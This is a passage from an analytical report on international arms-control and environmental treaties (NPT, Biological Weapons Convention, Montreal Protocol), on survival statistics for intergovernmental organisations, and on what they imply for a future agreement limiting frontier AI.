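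The NPT also has the support of the strongest states. It preserves their lead over other countries, which gives them a reason to press others to comply. Realists would regard this as the whole explanation for why the treaty has lasted. It certainly helps explain why the United States abandoned two treaties that restricted its own forces while defending the NPT, which mainly restricts other countries.

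### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975. Today there are nine: the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy had reason to stress the danger because he was arguing for a test ban, so the gap between his numbers and the real ones exaggerates what any treaty achieved. Comparing the periods before and after the NPT took effect is a little more informative. Six countries acquired nuclear weapons in the 25 years before, about one every four years. Four have acquired them in the almost 57 years since (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), about one every 14 years. The pace clearly slowed, but the treaty was not the only thing that changed.

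Alliances are the strongest rival explanation. A secret Pentagon memorandum of February 1963 named eight countries that would probably be able to build nuclear weapons within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. China, Israel and India built them. Of the five that did not, all but Sweden were allies under American nuclear protection. Italy, West Germany and Japan did not ratify the NPT until 1975 or 1976, so they had refrained from building nuclear weapons for years before the treaty fully bound them.

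But alliances do not fully explain which countries built nuclear weapons. Britain and France were American allies and built them anyway. Sweden had no ally to protect it, and still gave up its weapons programme around the time it joined the treaty. South Korea started a secret programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay, and ratified the NPT in 1975 under American pressure. In that case, the United States used the alliance as leverage to insist on a clear line set by the treaty.

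Cost matters too, though probably less. Pakistan and North Korea were poor when they built their bombs, so the expense cannot stop a determined government. It can discourage one that is only mildly interested, and the treaty adds to the expense because a member that wants a bomb has to hide its plants and buy parts through smugglers. Iraq revived an enrichment method that the Americans had abandoned soon after 1945, because it needed less export-controlled equipment.

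On this evidence, the NPT probably deserves a substantial share of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not most of it. Alliances kept several of the most capable countries from building weapons, and inspections then assured each country that its neighbours were not building them either. The treaty's future therefore depends on alliances that it does not govern. South Korea and Japan have the industry to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly, and if they stopped believing in American protection, the right to leave the treaty on three months' notice would matter far more than it has since 1970.

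## Two permanent bans with different records: biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol both have unlimited duration and, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, eventually forbid the same things to all their members. The convention, in force since March 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The protocol, agreed in 1987, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. No state has withdrawn from either. But the Soviet Union broke the convention on an enormous scale for 17 years, while governments have ended almost all production of the chemicals that the protocol first controlled.

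### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking whether states obey it. Britain proposed the treaty around the time the United States announced, in November 1969, that it would give up its own biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the British draft included on-site verification, but the Americans and Soviets removed it when they negotiated the final text. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), an essay collection from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists the lack of verification among the convention's main limitations.

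Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. Scientists were to use the new techniques of genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. It included at least seven reserve factories, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. A former senior manager put the programme's total staff at about 70,000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, while the Federation of American Scientists' page *Biological Weapons* gives 25,000 to 32,000.

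The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while promising to end it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, suggests that ambitious biologists won support for genetic engineering by presenting it as a military need. Supporters of the programme probably also argued that the Americans had only pretended to stop and had moved the work to companies and universities. Inspections in the United States would have helped sceptical officers answer this claim, though perhaps not decisively. American agencies had fed Soviet intelligence a similar false story for a time, but Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concludes that it did not affect the decision to expand.

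In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and outsiders could not establish the cause until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Western governments got their first inside account of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, when the director of one of its institutes defected. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to end it, without success. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme and denied that it existed.

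President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visits, but talks on how to arrange them ended in 1996 without achieving anything. Three of the laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. By then, Zilinskas notes, senior Russian officials were again claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

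Other governments took about 14 years to get good evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the ban, and then mostly just complained in private. They had more urgent business with Moscow, including German reunification and cuts in nuclear weapons. They also did not want to make biological weapons again, so they could not credibly threaten to do so in response.

The convention survived all this, and by February 2025 it had 188 parties. Secrecy probably helped, because the Soviet Union never openly challenged the ban by claiming a right to the weapons. Most members had never wanted biological weapons, so they had nothing to gain by leaving. The convention stayed in force even though one of its most powerful members violated it for years, so anyone who judged treaties only by whether they were still in force would have counted it as a success throughout.

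The convention has still been of some use. *The Next 50 Years* (2025), an explainer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, credits it with leading states to dismantle more than 20 offensive programmes. That may be too generous, since some governments were giving up these weapons anyway. But a state that wants them now has to hide them, which makes testing harder and creates a risk that defectors will reveal the programme.

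### The failed protocol and the talks since

From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare some of their biological facilities and accept visits. In July 2001, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states backed the chairman's text, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. The United States then rejected it. It was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol, according to an official cited by Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The Arms Control Association reported that at the end of the year the United States was also the only country to ask for a formal end to the negotiating group.

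The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, set out the reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so inspectors can visit every one, and an undeclared plant is suspicious. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would have seen a nearly random sample of sites, drawn from a group that was itself a nearly random sample, and might have learned commercial and military secrets.

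Mahley was right about small programmes, but his argument is weaker for large ones like the Soviet programme. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, inspectors visit 100 of them at random each year, and each visit to a weapons site has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. Over ten years, inspectors would have about a 1 per cent chance of exposing a single secret laboratory, but about a 36 per cent chance of exposing a programme with 45 sites. The country could lower that risk by leaving its worst sites off its list of facilities, but it would then have to hide them from defectors and satellites as well.

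The protocol might have failed even with American support. Mahley quotes another delegation's demand that parties to the protocol dissolve their separate export controls, which several Western governments would have found very hard to accept. But the United States offered no other system of inspection, and verification largely disappeared from the agenda for two decades.

A review conference in 2022 brought it back by setting up a working group on strengthening the convention. *What's Next?*, an account from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that the conference also added one post to the three-person unit that supports the treaty. The unit's annual budget is about $2.1 million, or roughly $11,000 per member state. The organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban had a budget of about $94 million for 2025.

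The working group has moved slowly. It ended a December 2025 session with only about half of its draft report agreed, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The annual meeting of all members opened and closed on a single day that month because Russia again objected to the rules on observers. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported the Russian position, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). At the meeting, the United States promoted a presidential proposal on AI and verification of the convention, though many details were unresolved.

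By August 2026 delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally. The Italian ambassador still warned that the whole process "risks imploding" if they failed to finish (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). One of the hardest remaining disputes is over the right to restrict transfers of biological materials and technology (NTI, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next review conference is due in 2027. Even full agreement would not bring inspectors, because the text on verification that delegates were settling in August was about what future discussions of verification might cover.

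The need for consensus explains much of this. If each of 188 members had an independent 1 per cent chance of blocking a proposal, it would pass only about 15 per cent of the time. Real members influence one another, so the true odds are probably better, but Russia's objections show that one determined state is enough to block a proposal. According to CBW Events, the negotiating group could have continued without the United States in 2001 if it had not needed everyone's consent.

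### What kept the Montreal Protocol effective

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The protocol that followed in 1987 required industrial countries only to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members later tightened this to a phase-out by 1996 for industrial countries and by 2010 for developing countries.

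Trade rules made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. The pressure grew as more countries joined. Suppose staying out saves a country 2 units but costs it 10 units times members' share of the world market. Staying out is worthwhile when members make up a tenth of the market, but joining is better once they make up more than a fifth. The negotiators made sure the protocol would start well above any such tipping point by requiring states with two-thirds of world consumption to ratify it before it took effect.

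Poorer countries also got money. China and India had little reason to give up cheap refrigerators to solve a problem that richer countries had caused, and they joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. The fund pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and rich countries have put more than $4 billion into it. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee, so neither group can run it alone.

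Expert panels on science, technology and environmental effects report to the members at least every four years. The technology panel draws on engineers from the industries concerned, who know which substitutes work and what they cost. The panels were valuable in the early years because ozone loss turned out to be worse than the negotiators had assumed, and substitutes became available sooner.

The protocol's most unusual feature is that members can respond to such findings by tightening the timetable for a chemical already on the list, without new ratification. This "adjustment" binds all members about six months after formal notice, whereas adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. If members cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority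 of the others. A government that objects can escape the adjustment only by leaving the protocol, which requires a year's notice.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have in practice adopted adjustments by consensus, including a 2007 decision to phase out HCFCs, a second generation of chemicals, ten years earlier than planned. However, a state that holds out knows that the others could outvote it. An AI agreement would need a similar way to update its rules, since any technical limit would soon go out of date. But great powers rarely accept majority votes on their own security. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union could not even agree to give up the veto over punishments for violating proposed atomic energy controls.

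Members of the Montreal Protocol usually respond to breaches by first offering help. Russia admitted in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs. Other governments paid much of the cost of closing its factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. This approach works when a state breaks the rules because it is poor or disorganised. It would not have ended the Soviet biological weapons programme, because Moscow wanted to keep it.

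### The CFC-11 episode

CFC-11 was once a common ingredient in insulating foam, and by 2010 reported production was close to zero. Old foam and equipment were still leaking it, but emissions should have kept falling. In May 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. The increase almost certainly came from new production.

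The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found foam companies in China that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the gas using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Nobody could trace the rest with confidence, because there were too few stations near other possible sources.

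Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. Emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level over the same period.

The members therefore took about six years to notice the cheating, but only another year or so to stop most of it. CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century, so a few extra years of emissions delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. The cheats seem to have been private companies breaking Chinese law, so the Chinese government had little reason to protect them. The outcome might have been different if a government had ordered the production.

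The ozone layer's recovery is slow but on course. In its 2022 assessment, the scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The ban led industry to replace many of the prohibited chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members then extended the protocol to HFCs through the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which took effect in 2019 and will cut their production and use by 80 to 85 per cent by 2047. More than 160 parties have ratified the amendment, and from 2033 they must stop trading HFCs with those that have not.

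### Which of the two an AI agreement would resemble

The Montreal Protocol has better institutions and procedures than the Biological Weapons Convention, but it also addressed an easier problem. Four differences between the problems matter most for AI.

Outsiders can detect a breach of the CFC ban more easily than a breach of the biological weapons ban. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the open air without the offending country's permission, while a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory even to a visitor. AI falls somewhere between the two, but on balance looks closer to biology. The largest computing centres need a great deal of electricity and cooling, and satellites can see them. Like the chemical plants in Mahley's comparison, they are limited in number and easy to recognise. But what a centre is computing is as hard to see from outside as what a biologist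 is growing, and the same machines can train a forbidden system or serve ordinary customers. Forbidden training also leaves nothing in the atmosphere for scientists to find six years later. Inspectors inside the centres, or limits on the amount of computing power, could make breaches easier to detect.

Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and some expected to profit from the change. Biological weapons also had a substitute, in nuclear weapons. Zilinskas reports that some Soviet officials saw no need for biological weapons because the country's nuclear forces were growing stronger. Whether AI has substitutes depends on what states ban. Specialised systems for designing medicines or predicting the weather could supply many of the benefits of more general and dangerous ones. A treaty that still allowed these systems would resemble the ozone case. However, no specialised system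 would make up for a rival's lead in general ability, so the states most worried about their rivals would not regard it as a substitute.

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Tens of thousands of laboratories could in principle work on biological weapons. The most capable AI currently comes from a small number of companies, mainly in the United States and China, and even fewer make the most advanced chips. With so few producers, AI now resembles the ozone case, which is the best reason for optimism in this comparison, but the resemblance may not last. In its foreword to the UNODA volume, South Korea observes that small laboratories can now do work on dangerous pathogens that once took the resources of a state. The same could happen with AI as training becomes cheaper. Unlike a refrigerant, a trained model can also be copied for almost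 nothing by anyone who obtains it.

An agreement might also try to control particular uses of AI, whoever produces it. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for a pact against using AI to create biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Pessimism about verifying such a pact is reasonable, because it would have to cover widely available software as well as laboratories. It would be a mistake to be equally pessimistic about verifying limits on a few dozen enormous computing centres.

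AI differs most from the ozone case in how much a cheat gains. If illegal CFC-11 saved foam makers $1,000 a tonne (an invented figure), 13,000 tonnes a year would be worth $13 million, which is very little for a government. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country joined in. In the repeated game with R = 3 and P = 1, cooperation would survive a detection lag of almost 50 years if the temptation were only 3.2, compared with about two years if it were 20.

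Biological weapons offered more to a government that cheated than ozone-depleting chemicals did, but less than one might expect. Soviet delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and germs are slow and hard to control in battle. An AI system much better than rivals' systems could be useful every day, in business and research as well as in war. A government might therefore be more tempted to cheat on an AI agreement than on either of these bans.

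The main argument on the other side is that dangerous AI, like ozone loss, could harm the country responsible for it. Once governments accepted the evidence about ozone, their interests conflicted much less. But similar evidence about AI would have to persuade even the most optimistic government in the race, without visible damage comparable to the ozone hole. If that government still expected to control its AI and win a lasting lead, money from a fund or the threat of losing trade would probably not stop it.

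## How long international organisations have survived since 1815

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol are famous partly because they have lasted, so they are a poor guide to a new institution's chances of lasting. A fair estimate has to include the institutions that failed, most of which few people remember. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compiled a record of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist.

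Their average age at death was 23 years. About 22 per cent of the deaths came within ten years of founding, and 51 per cent within twenty. These ages make organisations look more fragile than they are, because many of the 561 were too young in 2015 to have died old. A body founded in 1975, for example, could have been at most 40 when it died. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, corrected for this by including the ages of surviving organisations in their sample of 150, and put the median lifespan at about 65 years. Some last much longer. Of the 24 organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's record that states founded before 1900, 11 were still working in 2015.

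Eilstrup-Sangiovanni sorts the deaths into five kinds, with a few left over whose cause is unknown:

| How the organisation ended | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession: a new organisation took over its work | 61 | The League of Nations, replaced by the United Nations |
| Dissolution: its members agreed to end it | 58 | The Warsaw Pact, in 1991 |
| Desuetude: it did nothing for ten years or more | 48 | The Conference of Independent African States, which faded away after 1963 |
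| Merger or absorption | 40 | Two European space bodies that became the European Space Agency in 1975 |
| Expiry: its founding treaty ran out | 4 | The European Coal and Steel Community, in 2002 |

Successions and mergers account for 46 per cent of these deaths, and at least some of the work continued in those cases, so the headline figure of 39 per cent overstates how often cooperation ends. In Debre and Dijkstra's sample of 150 organisations, 36 died outright and another 25 were replaced by a new body or absorbed into an existing one. Their later study, *The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022), counts 140 outright deaths among 534 organisations, or 26 per cent.

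Lapses would be short if states replaced organisations promptly, but they replace some kinds much more readily than others. Technical bodies often end in peacetime because members want to reorganise the work, and a successor carries it on. Security bodies tend to end when relations between their members change, and usually have no successor. Even harmless technical work can stop for a long time. A small secretariat founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs stopped working during the First World War. States tried to revive the work between the wars, but no organisation took it on permanently until the World Health Organization (WHO) did so after 1948.

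### Wars and other upheavals

The death rate has varied widely by decade. Only one organisation died between 1900 and 1909, but 19 per cent of existing organisations died in the 1910s, 25 per cent in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s. The rate then fell to about 5 per cent in the 1980s, rose to about 18 per cent in the 1990s as the Cold War order broke up, and fell to 7.6 per cent in the 2000s. Decolonisation also raised the death rate in Africa, where at least half of the regional organisations died in each of the 1950s and 1960s.

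The First World War is a useful test because it affected many organisations at once. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts 16 of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914 as casualties, including those that ended in the decade after the peace settlement.

| Type of organisation | Existing in 1914 | Casualties by 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 25 | 4 (16%) |
| European | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Technical | 19 | 2 (11%) |
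| Social | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Economic | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Security | 2 | 2 (100%) |

The organisations that survived had an average of 14 members, compared with seven for those that did not, while the average ages of the two groups were almost the same. The number of organisations is small, especially in security, but the pattern also appears in the full record.

Some organisations survived the First World War only on paper. A conference on railway standards was deadlocked from 1914 until it dissolved in 1938 because France and Germany were fighting for control of it. The Rhine Commission, which dates from 1815 and is the oldest international organisation still at work, survived because the victors remade it. They moved its headquarters from Mannheim to Strasbourg, brought France back in, and added Belgium, Italy and Britain. Germany left in 1936, but the commission continued without it.

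The commission could resume its work after each war because nothing irreversible had happened while the river went unregulated. An institution that controls AI could not count on the same being true, so an AI treaty would have to keep working during a war.

### Which organisations last longest

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also used a proportional hazard model, which estimates how much each feature of an organisation raises or lowers its risk of death at any age, holding the other features fixed. Each additional member is associated with a risk about 3 per cent lower, so 30 more members would be associated with a risk about 60 per cent lower. Some of this association is probably reverse causation, since successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them. But a large and varied membership may also help an organisation survive, because a crisis in one region is unlikely to make it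 useless to all its members.

Some 28 per cent of global organisations have died, compared with 41 per cent of regional ones. The model estimates that the risk for European bodies is about seven times that for global ones, but this exaggerates the difference. It also estimates that restricting membership lowers the risk sharply, and regional bodies restrict their membership by definition, so the two effects largely offset each other.

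Survival also depends on what an organisation does. Technical and scientific bodies have a risk of ending about 40 per cent lower than economic ones. Security bodies have only a slightly higher risk than economic ones when successions and mergers count as endings. When these count as survival, security bodies' risk is about 80 per cent higher than that of economic bodies and nearly four times that of technical ones. If a technical body had a 2.5 per cent chance per decade of ending without a successor, it would have a 78 per cent chance of lasting 100 years. A security body with 3.8 times that risk would have a 37 per cent chance.

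An agreement to limit dangerous AI would be a security agreement, even if its rules were technical. The oldest technical organisations, such as the International Telecommunication Union (1865), the Universal Postal Union (1874) and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (1875), have lasted partly because members give up little by following their rules. A country that adopted its own definition of the metre, for example, would mostly inconvenience itself. The survival of these bodies is good evidence that an organisation can outlive empires and two world wars, but very weak evidence that states will keep obeying rules they have strong reasons to break.

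Staff size may be the feature founders can most easily control. Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with more than 50 staff had a 77 to 89 per cent lower risk of outright death than smaller ones, depending on the years included. Large secretariats can broker compromises, find new tasks and look for money elsewhere. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, for instance, the agency lobbied other governments to give more. But governments also pay for large staffs at organisations they already value, and Debre and Dijkstra do not claim to have separated the two explanations.

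Only four large organisations in the sample died outright. Great upheavals ended three: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which promoted computing, died because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, was competing with it. An AI organisation would also face rapid change in its field and competition from other organisations.

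Most surprisingly, withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures and loosely worded mandates had no clear effect on survival, although negotiators often work hard on them so that a treaty can adapt to shocks. Organisations that used majority voting were more likely than those that needed consensus to die in their first ten years or so, but less likely to die later. With only 36 outright deaths in the sample, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured survival, not performance. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening its limits, for example, clearly helps protect the ozone layer, whether or not it prolongs the protocol's life.

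Competition between organisations seems to threaten their survival less than one might expect, although Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that crowding may explain some of the deaths since the Cold War. *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, which examines 534 organisations, finds that those whose tasks overlap with others' are more likely to survive, provided they share members. The likely reason is that powerful states maintain several similar bodies so that they can take each issue to the one that suits them. This practice would help AI organisations survive, but it could also help governments avoid the stricter ones.

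### From death rates to forecasts

If the death rate stays constant, the usual survival formula turns it into a forecast for any period.

| Death rate per decade | Equivalent per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% (1980s) | 0.5% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 7.6% (2000s) | 0.8% | 45% | 0.04% |
| 17% (average, 1910s to 2000s) | 1.8% | 16% | practically zero |
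| 29% (1940s) | 3.4% | 3% | practically zero |

A median lifespan of 65 years corresponds to a death rate of about 1.1 per cent a year, in the middle of this range, so 1 per cent is a reasonable guess for an ordinary organisation. Counting organisations with successors as survivors would remove roughly half of all deaths and reduce a death rate of 7.6 per cent a decade to about 4 per cent. The chance of surviving would rise to 66 per cent for a century and 1.7 per cent for a millennium.

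The assumption of a constant rate may be wrong, however. In both large studies the danger is greatest in the first few decades, and it levels off when an organisation is about 40 or 50 years old. A different rule assumes that the risk goes on falling for ever. Suppose we have no idea whether we are looking at an organisation early or late in its life, so that its present age is equally likely to be any fraction of its total lifespan. The chance that it lasts at least t more years is then

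age / (age + t).

The International Telecommunication Union is 161 years old, so this rule gives it a chance of 161/1,161, or about 14 per cent, of lasting another thousand years. If organisations instead end at the constant rate of 7.6 per cent a decade, its chance is 0.04 per cent, less than one three-hundredth as high.

The rule is much less favourable to young organisations. It implies a hazard rate of one divided by the organisation's age, so a body that has existed for ten years has a 10 per cent chance of dying in the next year or so. Its chance of lasting another century is 10/110, or 9 per cent, compared with 45 per cent at the constant rate. The two rules assign the same yearly risk at an age of about 127. The rule that predicts a long future for the telecommunication union therefore gives little reason for optimism about a new AI organisation.

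The 31 organisations that survived the First World War offer a rough test of which rule fits better. They were about 38 years old on average in 1929, and 14 of them, or 45 per cent, still existed in 2015. That is higher than the 31 per cent or so that the falling-risk rule would have predicted, and higher than the 23 per cent or so that would have remained if they had closed at the same rate as organisations in general during those decades.

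Death rates may fall with age because organisations become safer as they grow older, as institutionalists would expect. But the same pattern would appear if some organisations were simply sturdier from the start. Suppose half of all organisations have a 20 per cent chance of dying in each decade and the other half a 2 per cent chance. The average rate is 11 per cent at first. After a century nearly all the fragile ones have gone and the average has fallen to 4 per cent, although no single organisation has become any safer. If that is what happened, a new body's risk would not fall just because it grew older. The older organisations were mostly global and technical, which gives this explanation some support, and age made no difference to survival during the First World War.

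The record is too short to show which rule is right. Very few organisations have lasted more than 100 years, the oldest is 211, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that estimates for the greatest ages are uncertain. Waiting would not help much, because of eleven organisations that are each 150 years old, about seven would survive the next century under the falling-risk rule and five under the constant rate, and luck alone could easily produce that difference. The rules give very different forecasts only for periods far longer than any organisation has existed, so a thousand-year forecast mostly reflects which rule the forecaster chose.

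Over the next hundred years, the state of the world probably matters more than either rule. One decade like the 1940s would do as much damage as four decades like the 2000s, and a race to build transformative AI might well cause such a decade.

### Organisations that exist but do little

Survival figures also include organisations that achieve almost nothing. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52 per cent as alive, 10 per cent as dead and 38 per cent as "zombies", which still operate but make no progress towards their goals.

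To tell them apart, Gray first checked a standard yearbook and counted an organisation as dead in any year when the yearbook omitted it or listed it as inactive. For the others, Gray used a model that predicts how much countries trade based on the size of their economies, the distance between them and links such as a common language. Gray counted an organisation as a zombie if it held meetings but its members traded less than the model predicted.

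On these figures, about 42 per cent of the organisations that still existed were zombies. If that share held for organisations in general, one with a 45 per cent chance of existing in a century would have only about a 26 per cent chance of existing and working. This adjustment is very rough. Trade depends on wars and recessions as well as on trade bodies, so Gray's measure shows whether members are reaching the goal, but not whether the organisation is responsible. It also misses organisations that find a new purpose. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade in its first 15 years, but later became an effective peacekeeper.

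Gray argues that organisations stay vital when they can attract good staff and let them act independently. A choice that looks harmless at the start can undermine this much later. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, partly to honour the prime minister who had helped to create it. Guyana was then fairly prosperous by regional standards. As the country grew poorer and the city more violent, the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. The founders of an institution meant to last a century would have to make many such choices without knowing how they would turn out.

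Some dormant organisations revive. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding full meetings in 1994 and held its next one in 2012, after the Arab Spring. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, to distinguish temporary stagnation from decline. This would take little effort and give early warning of erosion, but only when the erosion affects the organisation's schedule. It would not have detected the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which ran while the Biological Weapons Convention's review conferences met on schedule.

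### When members leave

A member's departure rarely kills an organisation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied withdrawals from 532 organisations since 1909 and found no general link between withdrawal and death. Their earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reports that about 16 per cent of withdrawals were followed by the organisation's death. But only 12 of the 130 dead organisations had lost a member through withdrawal, and about 40 per cent of the countries that left later returned.

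The effect of a withdrawal depends on which state leaves. An organisation is more likely to die when a founding member withdraws, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute to a loss of leadership and legitimacy. When an economically powerful member withdraws, the organisation is more likely to survive than usual, apparently because the remaining members reform it or unite, and the powerful state often returns. This second result offers limited reassurance, because powerful states have seldom left, and they may have left mainly organisations that were strong enough to manage without them.

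The League of Nations lost its purpose as it lost members, shrinking from 58 at its peak to 23 when it ended in 1946. According to Dijkstra and Debre, states thought the League had performed so poorly that creating the United Nations was worth the effort. They did so only after the Second World War, which the League had failed to prevent.

The United States is leaving dozens of international organisations, which will show how well they cope without their most powerful member. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation and treaty to which the country belonged. The resulting memorandum of January 2026, the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directs the government to leave 66 bodies as soon as possible, 31 of them in the United Nations system. They include the UN's climate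 treaty; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments; the International Law Commission; and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states report their weapons transfers. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), justifies the withdrawals on the grounds that these bodies operate contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty.

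The number 66 is hard to compare with earlier withdrawals because many of the entries are offices, funds or forums, not organisations that a state formally joins. For the UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. Two months later, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reported 488 withdrawals since 1914 and concluded that they are not becoming more common and are often temporary. That is reassuring about states in general, but less so about the United States, which has far more influence than the typical state that withdraws and is leaving many bodies at once.

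Departures also affect budgets. The United States is responsible for 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, the largest share of any member. An organisation can survive losing such a contributor, as UNESCO did after American payments stopped in 2011. But an organisation that survives with fewer inspectors or analysts may no longer do what its founders intended, and survival data would not show the difference.

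American policy on the WHO has changed with each recent president. Trump announced a withdrawal in 2020, Joe Biden cancelled it in 2021 before it took effect, and Trump gave notice again in January 2025. A treaty meant to last for a century would have to last through about 25 presidential terms. If the chance of withdrawal were 10 per cent in each term, the United States would have about a 7 per cent chance of staying in the treaty throughout.

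For many organisations, one country's temporary absence does limited harm. Climate scientists, for example, can keep writing assessments until the United States rejoins. A leading developer's absence from an AI treaty would be more dangerous, even if it were temporary.

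## The international AI bodies created since 2023

No treaty limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so a leading developer has no such treaty to withdraw from yet. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and exempts national security. Otherwise, governments have held a series of summits, set up a handful of national testing institutes and two UN bodies, and planned a line of communication between Washington and Beijing. Hardly any of these would count as an intergovernmental organisation, since they have little or no staff and money of their own.

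Three years is a short time to judge the AI bodies created since 2023. About 9 per cent of the organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's record ceased to exist within ten years of founding, so even a fragile body will usually last three years. It is more useful to examine what has happened to their purposes, because a body's purpose can start to erode while its members still meet.

### Four summits

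| Summit | Who signed the main document | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | To identify the risks of frontier AI together and develop national policies for them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU signed a wider ministerial statement, without China | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risk |
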